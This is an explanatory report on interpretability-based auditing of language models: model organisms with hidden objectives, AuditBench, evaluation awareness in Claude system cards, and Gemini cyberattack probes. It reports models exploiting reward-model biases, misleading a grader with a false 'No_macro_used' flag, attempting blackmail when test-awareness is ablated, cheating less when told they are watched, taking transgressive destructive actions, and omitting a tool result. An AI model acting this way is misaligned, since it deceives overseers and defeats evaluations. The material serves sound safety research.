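
When an NLA's description suggests that a model suspects it is being tested, researchers have no known answer to check the description against. They can set up a case with a known answer by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. Researchers call a model altered for this purpose a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

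Finding the right answer doesn't show that the investigator needed to look inside the model. Talking to the model might have worked just as well with far less effort. A fair test therefore includes a simpler method applied to the same problem.

### One motive behind many odd habits

The best-known model organism is a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built for a 2025 experiment. Its hidden objective is to exploit mistakes made by reward models, which companies use to score a model's answers during training.

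According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, the first stage of its training included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases said to be shared by all reward models, such as a bias towards chocolate in recipes and one against telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

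A user would notice only odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. In what Anthropic calls an auditing game, investigators have to find the single hidden objective behind these habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it.

People can uncover a hidden objective, but it is less clear how much interpretability contributed. The tools worked by helping auditors trace the habits back to the training data, where the invented documents revealed the objective. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, also did this well without any interpretability. Marks later wrote that his main lesson was that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than the team had realised.

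Auditors can't rely on that route. Outsiders rarely have a company's training data, and even the company may struggle to find the harmful data, which may be extremely rare or may not exist as a distinct set of documents. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives this as the reason for trying to read the motive directly from the model's activations.

### Letting AI agents play

Four teams are a very small sample, and people can't play again once they know the answer, but researchers can restart an AI agent from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised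 the success rate to 42%. They had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the altered model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE used this way is little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating data. It would be much less useful for finding a flaw that no document describes.

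For their own test of NLAs, they therefore trained both the NLA and a new SAE on generic text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the earlier experiment. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the activations across the answer, and found the habit described as an example of known reward-model biases.

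| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Finds the motive in under 3% of runs | 12 to 15% |
| First stage only, with the invented documents | Search alone works well | No improvement |
| All of it | Less successful than with the first stage only | Improves |

The last two rows show how much an agent's success depends on where it looks. With only the first-stage data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. With everything available, it mostly searched the later data, apparently because it expected the problem to have started there.

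SAEs didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for individual biases, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. NLAs helped the agent identify that idea, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found.

A success rate of 12 to 15% means that about seven runs in eight fail. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, ten runs have a 75% chance of at least one success. But in a real audit nobody would know which of the ten reports was right, so someone would have to check them all.

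Two details of the design may have favoured the NLA. First, the researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules had undervalued. This was reasonable, but it also helped the tool they were testing. Second, the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the Oxford paper and might have mentioned it even if the activation didn't contain it. However, NLAs for a later layer often named particular biases but never connected them to reward models, which suggests that the descriptions do depend on what the activations contain. An auditor who had chosen the later layer would therefore probably have missed the motive.

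The J-lens gives shorter clues. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports finding "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one disposed to write malicious code. These words fit the planted behaviours well, but a researcher who already knows what to look for can pick them out much more easily. The agents in the NLA test did not have that knowledge, so their successes are better evidence that a tool can help in an audit.

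### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

A tool may do well on one model organism for reasons that don't apply to others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version invents citations about AI safety, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gets drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

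The team taught each behaviour by training the model either on sample conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the model not to confess, either by showing it only good examples of not confessing or by also penalising confessions. Penalising confessions made the models harder to audit. Combining the two teaching methods with the two methods of preventing confession gave four versions of the model for each behaviour.

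The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
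| Special prompting methods, used by the agent itself | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Forced opening words, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Simulated user messages, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Plain text to continue, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools work without looking inside the model. They get it to write in an unusual position, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had it write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and usually found the behaviour. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent find it.

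Tools that read or changed activations helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training against confession, these tools reduced success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did make a large difference in one case. A model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Without extra tools, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With an SAE, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. But activation oracles led to success in 14 attempts, and two of the prompting tools each led to success in 15.

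Even when a tool produced a good clue, the agents often didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test outputs. The SAE showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools misled the agents. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents then spent time investigating those.

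These results measure a tool together with the agent using it. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence. The choice of prompts may also have put the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle at a disadvantage. They worked on activations from 50 general prompts, which might not trigger a behaviour that the model shows only to Anthropic researchers.

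### False alarms and natural flaws

Each of the 56 models has a planted behaviour, and an auditor that guesses it correctly isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor finds a problem, but not how often it would report one in a harmless model. False alarms matter because investigating every one may leave a company little time for real problems.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still have a 25% chance of flagging neither. The saboteurs were also easier targets than the models in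 the auditing games, because they hadn't been trained to hide what they did.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on one subject. Earlier research had found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

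The training method strongly affected results on the benchmark. Across tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which type is most like a production model with a natural flaw, so the team recommends testing tools on many types.

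The bias could also go the other way. A model with a natural flaw might not have been trained against confessing it, so ordinary questions could reveal the flaw. But conversation may fail where a model has a reason to hide something. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

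Planted behaviours test whether an investigator can find something unknown. If researchers know what they want to detect, they can collect labelled examples and train a probe, which usually takes much less work than building a dictionary of features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE would still be worth using if its features worked better than the probe on unfamiliar inputs.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect users with harmful intentions. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features should have less opportunity to do so, which was a good reason to expect SAEs to do well.

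The researchers trained probes on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and turned some harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to repeat it in capital letters. The final test used 3,850 prompts of a different kind, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

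The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and at least 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

No single SAE feature could match this, even on the training prompts. Probes that combined about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

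Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Its score of about 0.95 on the unfamiliar prompts means that it ranked the harmless prompt higher in roughly one pair out of 20, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the original probe.

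Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features transferred badly. The model may not represent harmful intent through a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have missed some of those concepts. The SAE may also have learned the accidental differences just as well as the meaningful ones, so a probe with only a few features could still rely on the wrong ones.

Marks objected that the experiment didn't test whether SAEs break activations into the right concepts. Even a perfect dictionary might not give better results on unfamiliar prompts, because a rule with fewer concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. A commenter on the same post added that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. An SAE that found the model's concept would then perform worse than a probe trained on the labels, although the SAE would be more informative about the model.

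Both objections limit what the experiment shows about understanding, but they don't make SAEs a better detector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a parallel study of other tasks, compared SAE probes with simpler methods on a wide variety of datasets and got a similar result. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, SAE probes did better only rarely, mainly when many labels were wrong and perhaps when there were few examples.

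The team had published more favourable results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the new results "substantially more negative" and warned that a dictionary's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

In 2024, Anthropic found that SAE features had an advantage over raw activations in a few scenarios for detecting requests about biological weapons. It still considered raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most, because features add a lot of complexity.

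### Steering against a written instruction

Telling the model what to do in its prompt is an even simpler alternative to steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of a public SAE collection. A language model wrote a small set of examples for each concept, so that methods that need labelled data could be included.

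A language model then judged the steered answers. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the user's instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 1.2, and an answer with a zero in any category scores zero. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" in response to every prompt.

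Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect the concepts. The examples included difficult cases that used a word in another sense. For example, a detector for river banks has to ignore banks that lend money. Taking the difference between the average activations with and without the concept was one of the simplest methods and one of the best at detection. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering.

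The comparison depends on the SAE's labels as well as its features. If a feature is labelled "baseball" but represents something else, steering with it will fail even if the SAE's features are good. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to separate the effect of poor labels from that of poor features. They chose features whose activity matched the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and labelled each feature with its tag.

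With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, but it didn't match prompting. The result shows that the earlier test had underestimated what some SAE features can do, but the conditions were also more favourable. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, filtered them with a score that predicts steering ability, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. They showed that good features exist, but not that a user could find one for any concept. Their method also needs labelled data, and a main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need any.

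They point out that comparing SAE steering with prompting can seem unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions. This doesn't matter to someone who wants text about baseball. But an instruction gives a researcher no evidence about what a feature does, so SAE steering can be useful for testing an explanation even when it is a poor way to control a model.

Neurons have done somewhat better against trained methods. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than trained classifiers. For steering, neurons were about as good as directions trained for the purpose. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them doesn't require training a dictionary. These results make neurons a reasonable choice when there are too few labelled examples to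 train a classifier, but they don't show that neurons steer better than an ordinary instruction.

### Looking for the unexpected

Defenders of SAEs often reply that these tests are beside the point, because a probe can only look for something a researcher has already thought of. A dictionary can show an unexpected feature, as happened in Smith and colleagues' own experiment. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. They checked and found that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could do well by detecting punctuation.

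They corrected this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods. The ordinary probe therefore benefited from a correction that the SAE had helped them make, and it would probably have done worse on unfamiliar prompts without it. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could uncover similar problems. For example, a researcher can run an ordinary probe over a large body of text and read the highest-scoring passages. If those passages are mostly questions, the researcher has found the same problem without an SAE.

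There is therefore some evidence that interpretability tools can help discover planted behaviours, but it is limited. In AuditBench, the SAE helped agents discover the bias against AI regulation, though other tools did so more often. The NLA test is stronger evidence for interpretability in general, because agents without access to the training data almost never found the motive by other means. It doesn't support SAEs, which were among the tools that failed.

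Marks sees another use for interpretability when researchers know what they want to change but can't collect examples that isolate it. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from short biographies, and in all the training examples gender is also a clue to the profession. Researchers can't tell from such data whether the classifier relies on gender or on the description of the job. Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to find and remove the part that depended on gender, without examples that separated the two.

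This result also looked less impressive once somebody tried the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but not that the general problem was easier too. For example, a model may learn to give either the answer it represents as true or the answer it predicts a person would believe, and the two agree wherever the person is right. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common, because a team willing to put great effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better examples. Their disagreement depends on whether researchers could recognise cases where the model is right and the person is wrong. For questions that no person can answer reliably, researchers might not be able to label the examples a probe would need.

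## Audits, investigations and monitors on deployed models

Nobody deliberately plants flaws in a commercial model, so researchers have no list of known flaws to check their findings against. Companies still use interpretability methods on these models to help decide whether a model is safe to release, to find out why it did something strange, and to watch for misuse after release.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

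Before a release, the developer puts the model in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave. Good behaviour in these tests is weak evidence if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this seems to be a test", but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often generated remarks that it seemed to be in a test. For the system card, the safety report published with a new model, Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations that represented being in a test and steered the model away from them. It then misbehaved more often, which suggests that its good record depended partly on detecting the tests. However, when Anthropic tried similar steering on a later Claude model, that model mentioned tests less often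 but misbehaved at about the same rate.

A follow-up on Sonnet 4.5 used the J-lens, which lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to say. In one of Anthropic's standard safety tests, the model learns that an engineer is going to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that during safety tests the lens showed words for strategy, such as "leverage", and for emotion, such as "panic", even when neither appeared in the output. Sometimes it also showed "fake" and "fictional".

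The researchers ablated the directions for words like these last two. The model then said it suspected a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%), up from 0 of 180. This rise is unlikely to be chance, since a true rate above about 2% would rarely produce no attempts in 180 runs. The model therefore seems to have held back from blackmail in some runs because it suspected a test.

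In the other 167 runs, or 93%, the model still did not attempt blackmail. It may have had other reasons to refuse, or some suspicion may have survived the ablation, because the J-lens finds only single-token concepts and "safety evaluation" is more than one token. The 7% also does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail a real person, since ablation puts the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

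### Suspicion that the model does not mention

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which write a description of an activation. In one run of the blackmail test, the model declined to blackmail, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But in one description, the NLA wrote that the situation felt like "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Because NLA descriptions contain many invented details, one such sentence is weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often suspicion appeared across many transcripts. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model grade whether the description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions received a positive grade. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions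 by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

To check the measurement, the team changed the conditions in ways that ought to raise or lower suspicion:

| Change | Expected suspicion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of ordinary use | Higher | Above 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% for internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from the idea of a test | Higher or lower | Moved the right way on all six tests |
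| Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with some differences small enough to be chance |

The model never voiced suspicion on seven of the ten tests above 5%. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. Some of the ten were ordinary ability benchmarks, and a few descriptions named the benchmark, such as the programming test SWE-bench.

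The comparison with ordinary use is less firm than the other two. The 4% is 2 of 50 sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both flagged sessions were conversations about how to design tests. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test that scored 6% may not differ from ordinary use. The flagging rule also magnifies small errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged from those errors alone.

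The steering result is better evidence, because the researchers changed the model's internal state directly and the descriptions changed to match. The result held even on two knowledge tests where the model never mentioned being tested. But it shows only that the measurement moves in the right direction, not that a score of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

Someone could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it missed the first time, and a deceptive model could lie. They think an NLA is less exposed to both problems, since it sees a single activation and its training rewards a complete description, but they had not tested this. They also accept that a probe might work.

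### How the results enter a release decision

Measurements like these are now a regular part of Anthropic's system cards. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on white-box analysis (analysis of a model's internals). According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the card, this analysis found that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

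Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) during the training of this model. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, describes an SAE trained at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, with features labelled "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", among others. *Section 4b* of the notes describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and checked them for features related to deception, cheating for reward, distress and awareness of tests. Reading an SAE takes much less computation than reading an NLA, so a company can apply it to far more text.

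Models can also show a form of test awareness in training, where a program or another model grades each attempt at a task and the model may learn to please the grader instead of doing the task. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of the script. According to the NLA descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues quote from the card, this was a trick to mislead a grader. A reader of the transcript could see that the variable's value was wrong, but the model wrote nothing about a grader or why it had added the variable.

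Hidden awareness of grading seems to be fairly common in some kinds of training. A summary by the company Digital Applied (2026) of the card for Fable 5, the general release of June 2026, reports it in about 24% of training episodes on programming tasks where the risk of cheating the grader was high. In 6%, the model was actively trying to exploit the grader. The awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work rather than the code itself. For instance, the model stressed its own transparency.

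The newest models score higher still on awareness of tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards, came out on November 9, 2026. For the 5.2 card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, lists the results:

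| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counts transcripts where the model merely considered that it might be in a test. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, awareness of being tested changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The awareness would hardly matter if it only changed how the model phrased a refusal, but it would make the whole audit unreliable if it led the model to refuse harmful requests it would otherwise have accepted.

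An outsider can measure part of this effect without access to the model's internals. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment also can't show how often Fable 5.2 suspects a test when nobody mentions one, and measuring that requires internal evidence.

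Outside testers, including Apollo Research and METR, have for some time treated models' awareness of being tested as a serious problem. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Apollo saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR named the same problem as its main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model.

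It is hard to say how much the internal evidence counts in the final decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad models, the details of how the current models were trained, and the results of the alignment assessment. White-box analysis contributes mainly to the alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

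None of these checks sets a threshold that a model must pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the company's assessments of major risks as gathering a lot of data and then making a judgement, though he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. Behaviour prompted the one recent change in Anthropic's rating. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept it at "low" in September.

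Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company that sells the models, and that company chooses which transcripts to analyse and which results to publish. It is clearly not hiding the problem of test awareness, since it publishes a measure that shows this awareness rising in its own models. Outsiders can repeat peralice's test but not an NLA reading of Opus 4.6, because the weights are secret.

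### Why a model answered in Russian

Investigators of a single strange behaviour have an advantage over auditors of a whole model because they already know what happened and need to find only the cause. They can often test a proposed cause by checking its predictions outside the model.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka in an English message and got a reply in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, as though the model had already inferred that the user's first language was Russian. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the reply was still in Russian, which suggests that the word had not prompted the switch.

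The researchers then took five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out the explanation that the NLA just tends to mention foreign languages.

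The team suspected that the model had learned to keep looking for signs of a user's "real" language from faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. To predict such a response, a model must work out the original language from the English text. The team searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

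This is the most convincing of the investigations because the internal evidence led to a specific, correct prediction about something outside the model. The transcripts alone would have shown only that the model sometimes switched languages. The malformed examples are a very likely cause, although the direct test would be to remove them, retrain and see whether the switching stops.

The audit used NLAs to trace a second fault to training data. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out repeatedly that the answer to a problem was 24 but kept writing 48, with growing signs of frustration. The researchers called this "answer thrashing" and suspected that the model had memorised maths problems paired with wrong answers.

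### A wrong result and a broken rule

Transcripts are least informative about motives. In another test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492, although it had instructions to report results accurately. It might have set out to deceive the user, or relied on its own calculation and ignored the tool.

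The NLA descriptions supported the second explanation. They indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

They checked the claim that the model had calculated the answer in advance with an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When it wrote its answer, it attended to both its own earlier result and the tool's 492, but more strongly to its own. Two different methods therefore support this claim. The claim about motive has much weaker support because it depends on the absence of deception from the earlier NLA output, and NLAs do not capture everything.

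Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analysis indicates it is aware the actions are transgressive while it takes them. Researchers could not establish this awareness from a log of the actions, because a model that misunderstood its permissions might do exactly the same things. If the model is aware, better instructions about what is allowed would not be enough to stop it.

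But Templeton and colleagues cautioned, when discussing deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, that a model can represent an idea without acting on it. To show that the awareness affects behavior, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model acts differently, as they did with the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

Like the attribution-graph cases, these investigations are a selected sample. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose them to show what NLA descriptions are like, and do not report how many investigations gained nothing from the descriptions.

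### A probe for million-token prompts

Companies can't investigate every conversation, but they can run a small classifier on all of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results shaped the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

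Probes are attractive because they add little cost, since they use activations that the main model computes anyway. Having a second language model read every prompt may double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the first. The team estimated that its probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

Smith and colleagues had found in 2025 that an ordinary probe detected harmful prompts almost perfectly, even with unfamiliar disguises. Those prompts were short. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and an attacker can put one harmful request in the middle of a huge amount of harmless code. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

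score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, n is the number of tokens and w is the list of weights the probe learned. Suppose harmful tokens score 10, ordinary tokens score −1, and the alarm goes off when the average reaches 2. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 4.5 and sets off the alarm. If the same 100 harmful tokens are mixed with 999,900 ordinary ones, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

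An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant. This works for short prompts but not for very long ones. If each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the harmful tokens make up 99% of the weight in the short prompt but only 1.5% in the long one, so the long prompt's score is about −0.84.

The team's first solution, MultiMax, uses the highest token score instead of an average, so extra harmless text can't dilute the signal. But a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If that happened once in 10 million tokens, a 1,000-token prompt would almost never cause a false alarm, while a 900,000-token prompt would cause one about 9% of the time.

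The design the researchers chose for further tests combines the two ideas. It takes a weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. With equal weights, one stray token scoring 10 among nine ordinary ones gives an average of 0.1, which doesn't trigger an alarm, while ten harmful tokens in a row give an average of 10.

They trained nearly all the probes on short prompts only and then tested them on long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens when harmless. The last column covers short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories to disguise them:

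| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe, with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

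Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for such prompts do not fit in the chips' memory. Training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the best one reduced the error much less than a better design did.

The researchers also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and found one similar to MultiMax on its own. Its final probe performed about as well as the selected one.

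### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary programming prompts and missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks. If a million prompts included 100 attacks, it would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore set the alarm thresholds using a formula in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

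The team got better results by pairing the probe with a language model prompted to spot attacks. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. In one setting, only 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pair made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The team also reports that a pair could outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

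This arrangement works because most prompts are easy to classify. It helps less against someone trying to evade it, since a disguised attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the language model. The selected probe missed over 40% of the disguised attacks, and Flash missed about a fifth. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested only users' input, not Gemini's answers, and their main experiments covered only cyberattacks.

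Unlike in the audits of test awareness, the team behind the Gemini study could count errors, because cybersecurity experts had labeled many of the prompts as attacks or legitimate requests. Some of the labels are probably wrong, and Google wrote both the tests and the probes, but a reader can still see where the method fails.

### Detecting intent without explaining it

Like any probe, the Gemini probe detects a property without explaining it. Its success does not show how Gemini identifies a request as harmful, or whether that information contributes to a refusal.

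It is also unclear exactly what the probe detects. The selected probe gave false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but on 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a famous break-in worked. It has therefore probably learned to detect partly the subject of the conversation, not just the user's intention. Flash gave false alarms on 14% of the same questions, so the problem is not limited to probes.

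Probes built on SAE features offer a partial remedy, because each feature has a label that suggests what the probe relies on. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, has used such probes, which it developed with Goodfire, to find personal information in messages to its AI agents. The probes were trained on invented messages because Rakuten could not train them on its customers' real ones. Reading the labels might reveal that a probe depends on, for example, the layout of an address and could therefore miss an address written another way. However, the labels do not show how the model recognised the address.

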